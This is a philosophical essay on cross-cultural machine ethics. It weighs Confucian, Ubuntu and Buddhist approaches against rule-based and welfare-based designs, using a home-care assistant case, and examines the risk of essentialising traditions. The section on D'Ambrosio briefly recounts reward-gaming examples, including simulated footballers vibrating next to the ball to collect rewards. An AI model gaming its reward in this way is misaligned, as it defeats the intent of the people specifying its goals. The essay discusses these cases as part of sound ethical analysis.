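# Cross-cultural machine ethics and the risk of essentialising philosophical traditions

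## Machine ethics, three kinds of moral reasoning, and what essentialising means

Machine ethics is the study and engineering of machines that take moral considerations into account. Philosophers and computer scientists named the field and first described it formally in the 2000s. They aimed to build artificial moral agents, machines designed to make or act on moral judgements, whether or not they understand them. Most of the theories they have tried to put into these machines come from European and North American philosophy. Some philosophers now argue that Confucian, Daoist, African, Buddhist and other traditions offer ways of judging better suited to the task, because they start from context, admired people or relationships. Critics reply that these philosophers treat each tradition as uniform, unchanging and isolated from the others, an error the critics call essentialising.

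Machine ethics is closely related to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes the two by where their values come from. Alignment researchers tend to draw on human feedback and political ideas of consensus, partly because moral philosophers disagree. Researchers in machine ethics usually take a moral theory and try to make a machine act on it.

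Most work in machine ethics sets aside the question of whether a machine can be a moral agent at all. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose work helped to found the field, showed how to do this. They described a "functional morality" that lies between a device with little autonomy or moral sensitivity and a human being. A machine with functional morality has moderate autonomy and can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and choose acceptably. Vishwanath and Slavkovik give the example of a self-driving car that assesses dangers while it plots a route. An engineer can try to build such a machine without a theory of consciousness.

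### Rules, learning and the choice of a theory

Allen and colleagues also sorted the ways of building such an agent into three kinds. In a top-down design, programmers write moral rules into the machine before it starts work. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from data or from its surroundings which features of a situation matter and which actions people praise. A hybrid design combines the two, for instance by training a system on examples and then ruling out certain actions. These terms have become common vocabulary. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found Wallach and Allen's ideas throughout.

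Top-down design is limited because nobody can write rules for every situation. When a machine learns from examples instead, its designers lose control over what it learns, and it can only reflect the people who supplied the examples. For example, Delphi, a model built to predict moral judgements, predicts those of participants in the United States.

The designer needs a moral theory as well as a method of construction, and usually considers three. Consequentialists judge an action by its results; utilitarians, the best-known among them, want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Deontologists judge an action by norms that permit or forbid it, such as Immanuel Kant's demand that we never treat a person merely as a means. Virtue ethicists focus on character and ask what an honest or compassionate person would do. Researchers have tried all three on machines. Singh, for example,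 automated a version of Kant's ethics in a formal logic of conditional obligation, and Compson argued for health-care AI built around the virtue of compassion.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that current AI is already utilitarian by design, since training maximises a reward or minimises an error. This doesn't seem to follow, because a utilitarian wants the most welfare for everyone affected, and a training score need not measure welfare. A designer could just as well give the highest score to a machine that never breaks a promise. Vishwanath and Slavkovik themselves grant that designers can add norms and constraints.

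### A father, his daughter and a prescribed drug

Suppose an elderly man lives alone and has a home-care assistant, a machine that talks with him, dispenses his tablets and keeps a log. Some weeks ago he stopped taking a drug his doctor had prescribed. The assistant logged this, and he has asked it not to tell his daughter, who manages his care. She now asks the assistant directly whether her father is taking his medicine.

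The assistant could follow a fixed privacy rule that it must never disclose a person's health information without that person's consent. The man has not consented, so the assistant must not tell his daughter whether he is taking the tablet. He can know in advance what the assistant will do, and an inspector can check afterwards whether it did so. But the rule doesn't settle what the assistant should say to her. "Yes, he is taking it" would keep the secret but would be a lie, and the privacy rule doesn't forbid lying. If the programmer adds a rule against lying, the assistant can only decline to answer, and a daughter who has always had an answer before will draw her own conclusion. The privacy rule also applies in the same way whether the tablet is for heartburn or prevents strokes, whether the man has weighed the side effects or has forgotten what the tablet is for, and whether his daughter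 or a curious neighbour is asking. A programmer can write exceptions for these cases, as medical codes do, but then someone or something must judge whether an exception applies.

A simple welfare calculation runs differently. Let *p* be the chance that he comes to serious harm this year if his daughter does not know, *q* the lower chance if she does, *H* the badness of the harm, and *C* the cost of telling her, which includes the quarrel, his humiliation and his lost trust in the assistant. The assistant should tell her when

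(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

With invented figures of 10% for *p*, 4% for *q*, 100 for *H* and 3 for *C*, telling her prevents 6 units of expected harm, which is more than *C*, so the assistant tells her. If we raise *C* to 8 because a man who feels betrayed may stop confiding in the assistant altogether, it doesn't tell her.

Unlike the privacy rule, this formula accounts for the danger of stopping the drug. But it counts the man's request only as a source of future distress, so if he never found out, most of *C* would disappear, along with the request's effect on the result. It also ignores the fact that the person asking is his daughter, unless her involvement lowers *q*. Careful consequentialists can reply by counting the value of a general practice of keeping confidences, or by treating his control over his own life as a good in itself. The designer must then decide what to count and how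 heavily, which the formula does not settle.

### The complaint that the choice is Western

Some authors trace such omissions to the canon from which the theories come. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, argue that canonical Western ethics, from deontology to consequentialism, seeks principles that hold regardless of time, place or context. This assumes that a moral principle can be separated from the circumstances in which people came to hold it. They contend that the supposedly neutral human being left after this separation has been a privileged white Western man. They contrast this canon with Black feminism, care ethics, and the traditions of Asian and African scholars, which they say often start from down-to-earth problems. They add that attempts to bring these traditions into AI ethics remain marginal, partly because too few people can teach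 the less common philosophies.

McKinlay and colleagues report a survey of artificial moral agents by Zoshak and Dew, who concluded that Western ethical values dominate the design of these agents at the expense of other theories. The survey by Birhane and colleagues is weaker evidence of Western dominance because they did not score where each paper's moral theory came from. They analysed 526 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, published between 2018 and 2021, and scored whether each dealt with concrete uses and lived experience, how far it addressed harmed groups, and whether it named them. They found the treatment of marginalised groups shallow.

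The complaint combines an objection about origin with one about form. The first is that the theories come from one part of the world while the machines act on people everywhere. The second is that the theories are too abstract to guide anyone in a particular kitchen with a particular father and daughter. Either objection can apply without the other. A rule written in Beijing may be as abstract as one written in Kant's Königsberg, and virtue ethics, which is on the usual list of three, is Western without being a set of rules. Someone troubled only by abstraction could therefore look for a remedy within Western philosophy. Authors who turn to Confucian or African thought generally hope to answer both objections, so they need these traditions to reason differently as well as come from elsewhere.

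### Context, exemplars and roles

Contextual reasoning means judging a case by its particulars, without deriving the verdict from a fixed general rule. Vishwanath and Slavkovik mention a related theory, moral particularism, whose adherents want reasoning from case to case. Suppose that the drug lowers cholesterol, that it gave the man cramps, that his mind is clear and that he sees his doctor on Thursday. Then it seems right for the assistant to say nothing until Thursday. Suppose instead that the drug prevents seizures and that he has begun to lose track of what day it is. Then the assistant should tell his daughter tonight. The contextual reasoner reaches a different verdict by noticing that the new facts change the meaning of his request, which was a decision in the first case but may be a symptom in the second. She doesn't need to look up an exception to a rule. The drawback is that neither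 father nor daughter can know beforehand what the assistant will do.

Exemplar-based reasoning means deciding what to do by looking to admired people and how they acted. One exemplar might be a district nurse whose patients still talk about her years after she retired. She never lied to a family or went behind a patient's back, and in this situation she would have sat with the old man until he agreed to ring his daughter himself. Anyone who asks only whether to tell or to keep quiet will miss that possibility. But someone still has to choose the exemplar and decide what counts as doing the same. The nurse had known the family for thirty years. A machine that copies her words has no such history with them, and the man may find those words nagging rather than caring.

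Relational reasoning means judging what to do by the roles and relationships of those involved. Because the daughter has taken on her father's care, she has a claim to an answer that a neighbour would lack, even one who was just as worried and could help just as much. But a parent may have his own reasons for not wanting his child to supervise him. The assistant has a role too, though an unclear one if the daughter pays for the assistant and her father regards it as company. This kind of reasoning can overlook problems in the relationship itself. A daughter who manages her father's care may also bully him, and a reasoner who considers only what she is due as a daughter has no way to notice.

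The three kinds of moral reasoning are independent, though authors often mention them together as though anyone who rejects fixed rules must accept all of them. The rule "Always tell the child who looks after the parent" is entirely relational and also entirely fixed. A priest whom people admire because he never broke the seal of confession is an exemplar, and people learn from him a rule without exceptions. A doctor can weigh every clinical detail of a case without considering who is related to whom.

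The three kinds of reasoning can also conflict. In the case of the clear-headed man with the cholesterol drug, the particulars favour silence until Thursday, but the daughter's role favours telling her now, because she has answered for his care for years and has asked a straight question. Following the nurse's example, the assistant would do neither and go back to the father. So when an author recommends a tradition because it attends to "context and relationships", a designer still needs to know which takes priority when they conflict.

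### The four claims in essentialising

Essentialising a tradition means treating it as uniform, unchanging, isolated from other traditions, and the cause of what its members think. Different evidence is relevant to each of these four claims. The examples in the table are claims someone might make about Confucianism.

| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | All Confucians put duties to family before duties to strangers. | A Confucian thinker or text that disagrees |
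| Permanence | Confucians today believe what Confucius taught. | A change of doctrine or practice that historians can date |
| Closed boundaries | Confucian ethics owes nothing to other schools. | Borrowing, or long argument with outsiders |
| Causal power | She trusts the care robot because she grew up Confucian. | Another cause that explains her trust as well or better |

One can hold some of these claims and reject the rest. A historian might think that a church has revised its doctrine in every century but that its members all believed the same thing at any given time. Someone else might think that a culture is divided internally but isolated from its neighbours. So a critic who cites one dissenting Confucian refutes the claim of uniformity but does not address the claim about causes.

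The philosopher Uma Narayan argued against this way of thinking in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998). She was writing for feminists, many of whom had learned not to speak of "women" as if all women shared the situation of a privileged few. She saw a new danger in stark contrasts between "Western" and "Third World" cultures. A sequel from 2000, *Undoing the ‘package picture’ of cultures*, which the network Women Living Under Muslim Laws (WLUML) reprinted in 2004, calls this error the "package picture", the view that cultures are like separate packages, with sharp boundaries and distinct contents.

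Narayan argues mostly from history. The ancient Greeks, with whom accounts of "Western culture" usually begin, did not see themselves as part of it, and English speakers began calling Europe "western", in contrast with the East, only around 1600. The label "Indian culture" dates from Britain's unification of many separate territories. Narayan also points out that cultures are not uniform, since a Western feminist may agree far more with an Indian feminist than with conservatives in her own country.

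Narayan's more troubling example of supposed permanence comes from Sierra Leone. According to Olayinka Koso-Thomas, people there gave up virtually all of the initiation rites that once came before female circumcision because they no longer had the time, money or social infrastructure for them. They kept the cutting, and its defenders still say it preserves tradition. Narayan calls this selective labelling, in which those with power describe changes they like as continuity and changes they dislike as betrayal. People inside a tradition can therefore essentialise it as readily as outsiders. British officials attributed "spiritualism" to Indians as a sign that they were unready for self-rule, and many Indian nationalists adopted the description as proof of superiority.

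She sometimes overstates the point. She calls the labels for cultures "arbitrary", which would make it hard to say anything about Confucian or Indian thought. Elsewhere in the same essay she claims, more carefully, that the real variation among people's beliefs and ways of life does not by itself determine where the boundaries between cultures fall. Those boundaries could still mark real differences, just as Dutch and German differ even though the line between them is partly political.

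In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said had examined an earlier and larger instance. He argued that European scholars, novelists and officials had together built up "the Orient" as a single object, the opposite of the West and in need of Western management. He cites a 1910 speech in which Arthur Balfour told the House of Commons that one could search the whole history of "the Orientals" and never find a trace of self-government. Balfour was treating many peoples as uniform and their politics as permanent. Said also cites Lord Cromer, who had governed Egypt for Britain and claimed that the Oriental mind caused what he considered the Egyptians' lack of logic. Said did not propose to replace this false essence with a truer one. The Syrian philosopher Sadik al-Azm nevertheless objected that Said, by tracing this way of thinking back as far as Homer, had come close to giving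 Europe an unchanging essence of its own. Anyone who writes about "Western ethics" runs the same risk.

Other critics focused on the portrayal of cultures as unchanging. Mohanty, in *Under Western Eyes* (1991), objected to feminist writing that uses a timeless "Third World Difference" to explain the oppression of women in very different countries. Keesing, in *Theories of Culture Revisited*, partly blamed his own profession, arguing that anthropologists had invented the tribal world of unchanging tradition.

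The causal claim is the easiest to make without noticing, because it can sound like respect for difference. In *Global AI Ethics*, Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) retell the case of a recent immigrant from Mexico who was not bringing his four-year-old, HIV-positive son to a California clinic for regular treatment. The doctor asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs about medicine were holding the father back. The anthropologist found that he drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work. The legal scholar Leti Volpp argues more generally in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism* that when commentators blame culture for what happens to minority women, they overlook other forces and the women's own choices.

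The clinic story is a single case, so it cannot show how often culture is the wrong explanation. Hagerty and Rubinov still expect cultural differences to shape how people respond to new technology, alongside literacy and broadband speed. But the story is a reason to check for other explanations before crediting culture. Suppose a survey found that families in Shanghai wanted the home-care assistant to inform the daughter more often than families in Copenhagen did. Before attributing the difference to Confucian ideas about parents and children, one would want to know who pays for an old man's care in each city and who is liable if he falls.

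### Generalising, overgeneralising and Nussbaum's two errors

One can accept all of this and still make general statements. "Most early Confucian texts give ritual a central place in forming character" is an ordinary, honest generalisation that readers can check against the texts. The speaker limits it to certain texts and a certain period, allows for exceptions and doesn't predict how a person in Shanghai will behave.

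Overgeneralising means saying something about a whole tradition that is true only of some of its texts, thinkers or periods. Someone who shortens "most early Confucian texts" to "Confucianism" has overgeneralised, and can fix the mistake by restoring the missing words. Essentialising is a mistake about what sort of thing a tradition is, and more careful wording does not always fix it. A scholar could correctly say that a belief occurs in every surviving text of a school, but still essentialise by treating that belief as the cause of how the school's descendants vote.

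Birhane and colleagues' claim about Western ethics is a useful test of the distinction. They write of "canonical" approaches, and they list care ethics and Black feminism, both of which have strong roots in the United States, among the challengers. They therefore allow for exceptions and don't present the West as closed and unanimous. But they treat deontology and consequentialism as the whole canon, and a reader of Aristotle could fairly object that this leaves out a good part of it. The fault, if it is one, is overgeneralising.

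A writer who is careful about scope can still misdescribe another tradition. In *Cultivating Humanity* (1997), Martha Nussbaum distinguished two opposite mistakes. Descriptive chauvinism is remaking the other tradition in the image of one's own, and descriptive romanticism is portraying it as so alien that comparison becomes almost impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* illustrates chauvinism with readers who take Confucius for a virtue ethicist on Aristotle's model. David Hall and Roger Ames opposed the customary translation of the title of the Chinese classic *Zhongyong* as "The Doctrine of the Mean" because it suggests Aristotle's account of virtue as a mean between extremes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* lists a similar pair, excessively stark contrasts and illicit assimilations, among the discipline's most frequent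 sins.

The designer of the home-care assistant could make either error. She might read a Confucian passage on what children owe their parents and conclude that it is the welfare calculation in other words, with more weight on family harmony. Or she might decide that a Chinese father has no notion of privacy, and have the assistant tell his daughter everything. The second mistake depends on essentialising, because it assumes that Chinese fathers are all alike and that their ideas have nothing in common with the designer's own. The first mistake, reading one's own theory into the text, does not require essentialising. Someone can know that Confucians have quarrelled, changed their minds and argued with Buddhists for many centuries, and still interpret every one of them as a version of Aristotle.

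## The case from Chinese philosophy for context and exemplars

Paul D'Ambrosio (2023), in *AI Ethics Beyond the Anglo-Analytic Approach*, argues that people who want more humane AI consult too narrow a range of philosophers. He starts with the familiar complaints that face-recognition software, trained mostly on white men, does badly with other faces, and that software that predicts crime from old police records sends officers back to the same streets. AI researchers usually respond with more data and better algorithms. When they do consult philosophers, they mostly choose analytic philosophers from the English-speaking world, who narrow a question down and define its terms as exactly as they can. D'Ambrosio thinks AI researchers learn little from them because both fields share a habit of abstraction. He recommends classical Chinese philosophy, above all Confucianism, to break this habit.

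### A rule for finding a spouse and a reward for helping a brother

D'Ambrosio finds the habit in *Algorithms to Live By*, a book in which Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths recommend computer algorithms for ordinary decisions. One is the 37% rule. Someone looking for a flat or a spouse lets the first 37% of the candidates go by, then takes the first one who is better than all of those. The figure comes from a short calculation. If there are many candidates in random order and the searcher passes over a fraction *x* of them, her chance of ending up with the very best is

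−*x* ln *x*,

which is highest when *x* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37. She must know in advance how long she will search, she can't go back to anyone, and whoever she picks has to say yes. D'Ambrosio objects that people looking for a spouse seldom meet these conditions, as Christian and Griffiths partly concede. More importantly, someone who follows the rule still has no idea what makes one candidate better than another.

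His examples about rewards are more telling. The economist Joshua Gans gave his daughter a sweet each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she soon began making the boy drink as much water as she could. Two programmers who rewarded simulated footballers for taking possession of the ball found that the players mostly vibrated next to it. Christian proposes to fix such schemes by taking away exactly what the child gains from the trick, so that repeating it earns her nothing. D'Ambrosio replies that everyone could see what had gone wrong before anyone did the calculation. Nobody could list in advance every trick a clever child might try, and being a good sister can't be measured in sweets.

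### From Socrates and Confucius to the person

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man on his way to prosecute his own father for murder and asks him what piety is. Euthyphro offers examples, but Socrates rejects them because he wants the essence that all pious acts share. They part without settling on a definition or on whether Euthyphro should prosecute. In a similar case in the *Analects*, a collection of the sayings and conversations of Confucius and his students, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he reported his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that in his village fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that uprightness lies in doing so.

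D'Ambrosio imagines Confucius scolding Euthyphro for being a bad son. He treats this conversation and Socrates' conversation with Euthyphro as typical of two traditions, though he admits that he is generalising broadly. Socrates sets particulars aside to reach an essence, while Confucius gathers as many particulars as he reasonably can and reasons from examples and models. D'Ambrosio illustrates the second approach with a remark in the *Analects* that a tiger's hide without its hair is like the hide of a dog or a goat. Only someone freezing in the wilderness would care only about the leather. Anywhere else the pattern matters, so anyone who dismisses it as ornament misunderstands what a tiger skin is to people.

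On D'Ambrosio's account of early Chinese thought, a person too cannot be meaningfully described apart from her roles and relationships, because her language, tastes and convictions all come to her through other people. Being filial (a good son or daughter), for example, takes both a parent and a child. The early texts also don't separate a reasoning self from its feelings. The word *xin*, which translators render as "heart-mind", refers to the seat of both reasoning and feeling, and *qing* can refer to an emotion or to the situation in which it arises.

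It follows that nobody starts out with a fully formed ability to choose. People acquire good judgement slowly, from teachers, friends, neighbours and old books, and also from *li*, or ritual, the learned forms of respectful conduct. D'Ambrosio compares ritual with parents making an ungrateful child say "thank you" in the hope that the child will come to feel grateful. These parents are trying to change the child, whereas Gans's sweets produced one kind of act without changing his daughter.

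If people and their choices are like this, a designer who reduces a case to a few variables before it arises may discard the facts that should decide it. D'Ambrosio therefore wants AI ethics to consider more of each situation, including the history, culture and feelings of the people in it. He ends with a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. Two rulers want to repay their kind host, Chaos. They notice that people have seven openings in the head and Chaos has none, so they drill seven for him, and he dies when they finish the last one. D'Ambrosio reads the story as a warning against turning spontaneous kindness into a system.

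The step from persons to design is the weakest in the argument. Even if relationships shape everything about us, we might still do best with machines that follow a few strict rules. D'Ambrosio's favourite design also points to a milder conclusion. It comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences, is unsure at first what they are, and learns about them from what people do. D'Ambrosio likes the machine's lasting uncertainty, but it still maximises something, and Russell did not need Confucian philosophy to devise it. So the argument gives designers a reason to widen what a machine considers and to keep its questions open, but not to do without mathematics. D'Ambrosio himself says that Chinese and analytic philosophers should both contribute.

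### Two students, a stolen sheep and a drowning woman

The case for contextual reasoning depends on particular passages, which support it to different degrees. In *Analects* 11.22, two students ask Confucius whether they should immediately practise what they have learnt. He tells one to consult his father and elder brother first and the other to go ahead. He explains that the first has so much energy that he needs holding back, while the second is timid and needs a push.

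A teacher with one fixed principle, such as "steer each student towards the middle", would have given the same two answers, so the passage doesn't show that Confucius reasoned without principles. It does show how much a reader loses by writing down only the advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* draws a further lesson about the *Analects* as a whole. Confucius tells his favourite student, Yan Hui, that restraining oneself and returning to ritual makes for *ren*, the chief Confucian virtue, often translated as humaneness. This may be a general doctrine or just what Yan Hui needed to hear.

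In the sheep passage, 13.18, Confucius leaves open whether a son should hide a graver crime and whether the family should compensate the sheep's owner, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A reader who overlooked these questions could easily turn his reply into the rule that close relatives never report each other, which would be relational reasoning with no attention to context.

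The Confucian thinker Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, took up a harder version, in which the legendary sage-king Shun's father kills a man. Mencius says that Shun could not have stopped the judge from arresting his father, because the judge had the authority to do so, but that Shun would have given up his throne and fled with his father to the edge of the sea. In another story, Shun's half-brother conspires to kill him. Shun still grants his half-brother a territory, but appoints officials to run it so that the inhabitants are safe from him. Both times Shun puts family first and still does something for justice. A programmer who entered only "family outranks justice" would get the ranking right but leave out what Shun does for justice. A relative of the man killed might reasonably object that Shun had not done enough, and the Mohists, early rivals of the Confucians, attacked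 this kind of partiality.

*Mencius* 4A17 contains the clearest argument about exceptions. Ritual forbade men and women to touch hands when giving or receiving things. Asked whether a man may pull his drowning sister-in-law out of the water by the hand, Mencius says that he must, and calls this *quan*, a word for weighing something on a scale. His questioner then says that the whole empire is drowning, and asks why Mencius won't bend the rules to save it. Mencius replies that one saves a sister-in-law with one's hand, but can save the empire only with the Way, the Confucian path of right conduct.

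Mencius allows the first exception because getting her out of the water requires touching her. He refuses the second because he thinks nobody can rescue a country from disorder by giving up ritual, which is part of the cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as reasoning by analogy from paradigm cases. A person starts from a case they are sure about, identifies the features that decided it, and extends the verdict to a new case only if it shares them.

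Mencius used the method again in an exchange with a Mohist named Yizi. Anyone who saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever its parents were. Yizi seems to have inferred from this that we owe everyone equal concern. Mencius replied that the child's innocence is what matters at the well. When a man chooses presents, it may matter more that one child is his brother's son and the other a neighbour's.

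A critic will ask how Mencius knows which feature matters. If he picks out the fact that only a hand can save the drowning woman, he seems to hold a principle already, perhaps "break a ritual rule when nothing else will save a life". A Confucian can accept this as a summary of the cases so far but deny that it will settle the next one. She would say that noticing a relevant likeness takes close attention and experience rather than deduction. If some principle always lies behind the analogies, an engineer can write it down and build a top-down machine. Otherwise, the machine will need many cases and a reliable way to identify which ones are alike.

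### Olberding's exemplars

People like Shun supply many of Mencius's paradigm cases. *An Origins Myth for the Analects*, a chapter of Amy Olberding's book *Moral Exemplars in the Analects* (2012), gives admired people a still larger role. Olberding adapts the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory that we can pick out good people before we can say what goodness is, just as people pointed to water and talked about it for thousands of years before any chemist knew that it was H₂O. She suggests that Confucius began with people his culture already admired, studied them to find out what made them admirable, and based his general remarks about virtue on what he found. She calls this account a myth because she offers it as a useful way to understand the text, whether or not it happened that way.

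Olberding's account changes how one reads the *Analects*. If the virtues get their meaning from particular people, then the stories about those people are evidence of what the virtues mean, and a reader who treats them as decoration will misunderstand the doctrine. Book Ten, for example, records that Confucius leaned forward in his carriage when he saw someone in mourning dress. Many scholars have skipped such details in embarrassment, but Olberding thinks they deserve close study because a student learns what respect is from how Confucius behaved.

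She also explains why imitation need not be copying. A small boy sees his mother drop a glass and stay calm. He admires her, but he doesn't drop a glass himself. When something goes wrong in his own life, he tries to react as she did. He has separated the details of his mother's situation from what he can use in his own, even before he can put the difference into words.

Confucius does something similar with tradition. In *Analects* 9.3 he accepts a cheaper silk ceremonial cap in place of the old linen one, but refuses the new fashion of bowing to a ruler only after climbing the stairs to his dais. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the late bow would have been presumptuous, whereas the cheaper cap did not diminish the spirit of the ceremony. Olberding finds no formula in the text for telling good changes from bad ones, and thinks readers must learn the difference from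 the lives it describes.

Harris (2013), in *Bringing the Sage Back Home*, argues that early Confucians often gave exemplary people a moral authority that did not derive from an outside standard. He contrasts this with Christians who ask what Jesus would do, and who usually take his example as decisive because they believe he embodied the will of God. If an admired nurse matters only because she exemplifies honesty, a programmer who can define honesty no longer needs her example. But if Harris is right, replacing a Confucian exemplar with a rule loses some of the moral content. He adds that Confucians could also justify or criticise an exemplar by appeal to other norms, so the exemplar is not an ultimate foundation.

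People can admire the wrong person. Olberding describes "fool's exemplars", who resemble good people as fool's gold resembles gold, and connects them with the "village worthy", a man of good local reputation whom Confucius calls a thief of virtue. She thinks people can expose such frauds by comparing them carefully with better examples. This works as long as most of the people they admire deserve it. A community that admired almost no one but bullies would have few better examples for comparison, and a machine that learned from that community would have the same problem.

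### The father's tablets again

These passages can help with the case of the old man who has stopped taking his tablets and asked his home-care assistant not to tell his daughter. Keeping his secret is a little like following the ritual rule in *Mencius* 4A17, in that it is a normal way to show him respect, and the example of the drowning woman suggests when to break it. Telling his daughter is like holding out a hand to the drowning woman if he is confused and the drug is for seizures, but it saves nobody if he is clear-headed and the drug is for cholesterol. The second half of the passage is also a warning to nervous designers not to treat every missed tablet as an emergency.

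The two students of *Analects* 11.22 are also relevant to this case. Suppose the old man had asked the assistant beforehand whether he could stop the drug. If he were headstrong, it should have sent him to his doctor before he did anything, but if he were timid and had put up with cramps for a year because he didn't like to bother anyone, it should have urged him to ring the surgery himself that morning.

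The sheep passage is less useful than it seems, because the daughter is one of the relatives who are supposed to protect the old man, and the assistant isn't a relative. Shun's example may be more helpful. The assistant could keep the confidence and still help the daughter. It could say that it won't answer for her father, ask her to talk to him today, and tell him that she has asked. She may well guess the truth, so he would lose part of his secret. But she would also have a daughter's task, since *Analects* 4.18 advises children who think their parents are wrong to remonstrate with them gently. She can't do that while a machine supervises him on her behalf.

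Two careful Confucians could still disagree about how near to drowning he is. D'Ambrosio would accept this, since he thinks early Chinese philosophers neither offered nor wanted final solutions to such problems. But the disagreement might be a serious problem for a manufacturer who has to decide what the assistant will do.

### Liu's seven rules

Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, offers that manufacturer more definite guidance. She draws on the same *Analects* to propose seven rules for robots, each based on a virtue.

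| Virtue | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Loyalty (*zhong*) | Fulfil its assigned role first and foremost |
| Reciprocity (*shu*) | Avoid doing to people what they would most dislike, if it has another option |
| Trustworthiness (*xin*) | Speak and act in a trustworthy way |
| Righteousness (*yi*) | Assess each situation flexibly and decide what fits it best |
| Humility (*gong*) | Be humble in manner and speech |
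| Respectfulness (*jing*) | Respect its task and the person it is talking to |
| Humanity (*ren*) | Help people to improve morally, unless loyalty or reciprocity forbids it, and refuse to help with wrongdoing |

Liu admits that Confucian ethics is not a system of rules and that she has interpreted it liberally. Her robot would also have a databank of what virtuous people have done, and it would learn from experience. She prefers "be trustworthy" to "never lie" because a good person sometimes lies, and the robot could learn from examples when to do so.

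Her first rule interprets loyalty unusually, as loyalty to a role and its duties instead of to a person. She puts it first because she wants powerful machines to remain specialists. A health-care robot should care for its patient, and should not judge whether his life is worth keeping or help him end it. What her robot would do about a runaway trolley also depends on its role. If the trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, a robot driving it should divert it, while a robot passing by should do nothing. No robot should push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

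Liu leaves out filial piety, although she calls family ethics the core of Confucianism. She regards filial piety as a one-way devotion that belongs to human families, and she fears a robot devoted to its designer in that way.

The rules give a designer less guidance than they seem to. To follow the second, Liu's robot has to rank what people dislike, with injustice, pain and loss on one scale, so its designer has to make the same choices as someone designing a welfare calculation. Liu notes that a robot that ranked injustice as worse than physical harm might join an uprising. The fourth rule requires the most fitting decision but doesn't explain how to reach it, which is what the designer wanted to know. Loyalty to a role can't guide the home-care assistant while its role remains unclear.

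### Whether a junzi can be a machine

Many Confucian scholars would object to Liu's whole project. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, traces their objection to *Analects* 2.12, where Confucius says that the *junzi*, the exemplary person, is not a vessel, meaning an implement with a limited use. An AI system that carries out programmed rules seems to be such an implement, whereas a *junzi* became good through the experience of being someone's child, friend or official. On this view, "Confucian AI" is a contradiction in terms. Seok also cites Sor-hoon Tan, who argues that AI lacks genuine human relationships and may displace the ones people have.

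Seok thinks the objection defeats only machines with rules written in from the top down. He would give a system a definite role, such as adviser or companion, and let it learn the duties of that role from the people it deals with. He complains that the chatbots of 2024 treated their users generically and anonymously, and applied one moral standard whatever the relationship. He concedes that perfect Confucian virtue is hard even for humans and would be very hard to build into a machine. He also leaves open whether a computer could have a heart-mind.

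Whether a machine can be a *junzi* is a separate question from whether a designer can learn from Confucius. "Not a vessel" bears on the first. An engineer who only wants a useful assistant can agree that she is making a vessel, and Liu comes close to calling robots vessels by demanding that they stick to their roles. A vessel can also be valuable. Elsewhere in the *Analects*, Confucius calls his student Zigong a vessel, and when Zigong asks what kind, Confucius names a precious one used in sacrifices.

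But Liu also calls her robots artificial moral agents, and she supports her rule of flexible judgement with a saying about how the *junzi* decides what is right. The objection does count against her here, because she asks a specialised implement to show the open-ended judgement that distinguishes a *junzi* from an implement. She would have to reply that the databank and the learning supply that judgement, but then the robots' moral judgement would come mainly from those parts of the design, and the seven rules would contribute rather little.

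### Who assigns the roles

If a robot's first duty is to its role, whoever assigns the role has a great deal of power. Classical Confucian roles are often unequal, as between ruler and minister or parent and child. In 2021 Morten Bay raised several challenges to Confucian virtue ethics in technology, including that it could entrench hierarchy. In the home-care case, for example, if the daughter pays for the assistant and sets it up, a machine loyal to its role and respectful to its employer may help her run her father's life.

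Qin Zhu, who has defended a role-based approach to robots, answers this worry with the idea of a just hierarchy, in which one party may rank above another without wronging them. Seok quotes an earlier definition by Zhu and colleagues, on which a morally competent robot fulfils the responsibilities of its roles and relationships well. On its own, this definition doesn't require the roles to be fair, so a robot could meet it by serving a tyrant well. Zhu's reply therefore succeeds only if a Confucian can say what makes a hierarchy just.

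The classical texts partly answer this, since they give duties to both sides of a relationship. Confucius expects a ruler to treat his ministers with ritual propriety, and Liu notes that a loyal minister in the *Analects* counsels his ruler and doesn't obey blindly. Xunzi, a Confucian who came after Mencius, distinguished serving one's parents from obeying them, and held that a good son refuses an order that would disgrace the family. By this standard, a role is unjust if its holder may never object. A designer could apply the standard by having the assistant politely tell the daughter that she is bullying her father.

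However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the classical Confucians argued that a subordinate who speaks frankly needs protection from an angry ruler. The assistant would be similarly unprotected, because the daughter could turn off its criticism or buy a more agreeable model.

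## The case from Ubuntu and Buddhist thought for relational reasoning

Confucians who reason from relationships, thinkers who draw on Ubuntu, and Buddhist philosophers all think ethics goes wrong when it begins with separate individuals and adds their relationships later. These Confucians start with particular roles, such as parent and child, and so inherit any unfairness in those roles. Thinkers who draw on Ubuntu, a family of southern African ideas about becoming a person through other persons, start with a kind of relationship that any two people can have. Buddhist philosophers start with a more basic doctrine, that nothing exists independently.

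One good argument for relational reasoning starts from the fact that nobody acquires a language, a conscience or the ability to plan a life alone. Much of what people value most, such as trust and friendship, exists only between people. Some wrongs are also hard to explain except as damage to a relationship. Suppose a man reads his wife's letters for years, learns nothing of interest, and she never finds out. He has still wronged her, and the natural explanation is that she was not living in the marriage she thought she had. A welfare calculation would miss this wrong because he caused her no pain.

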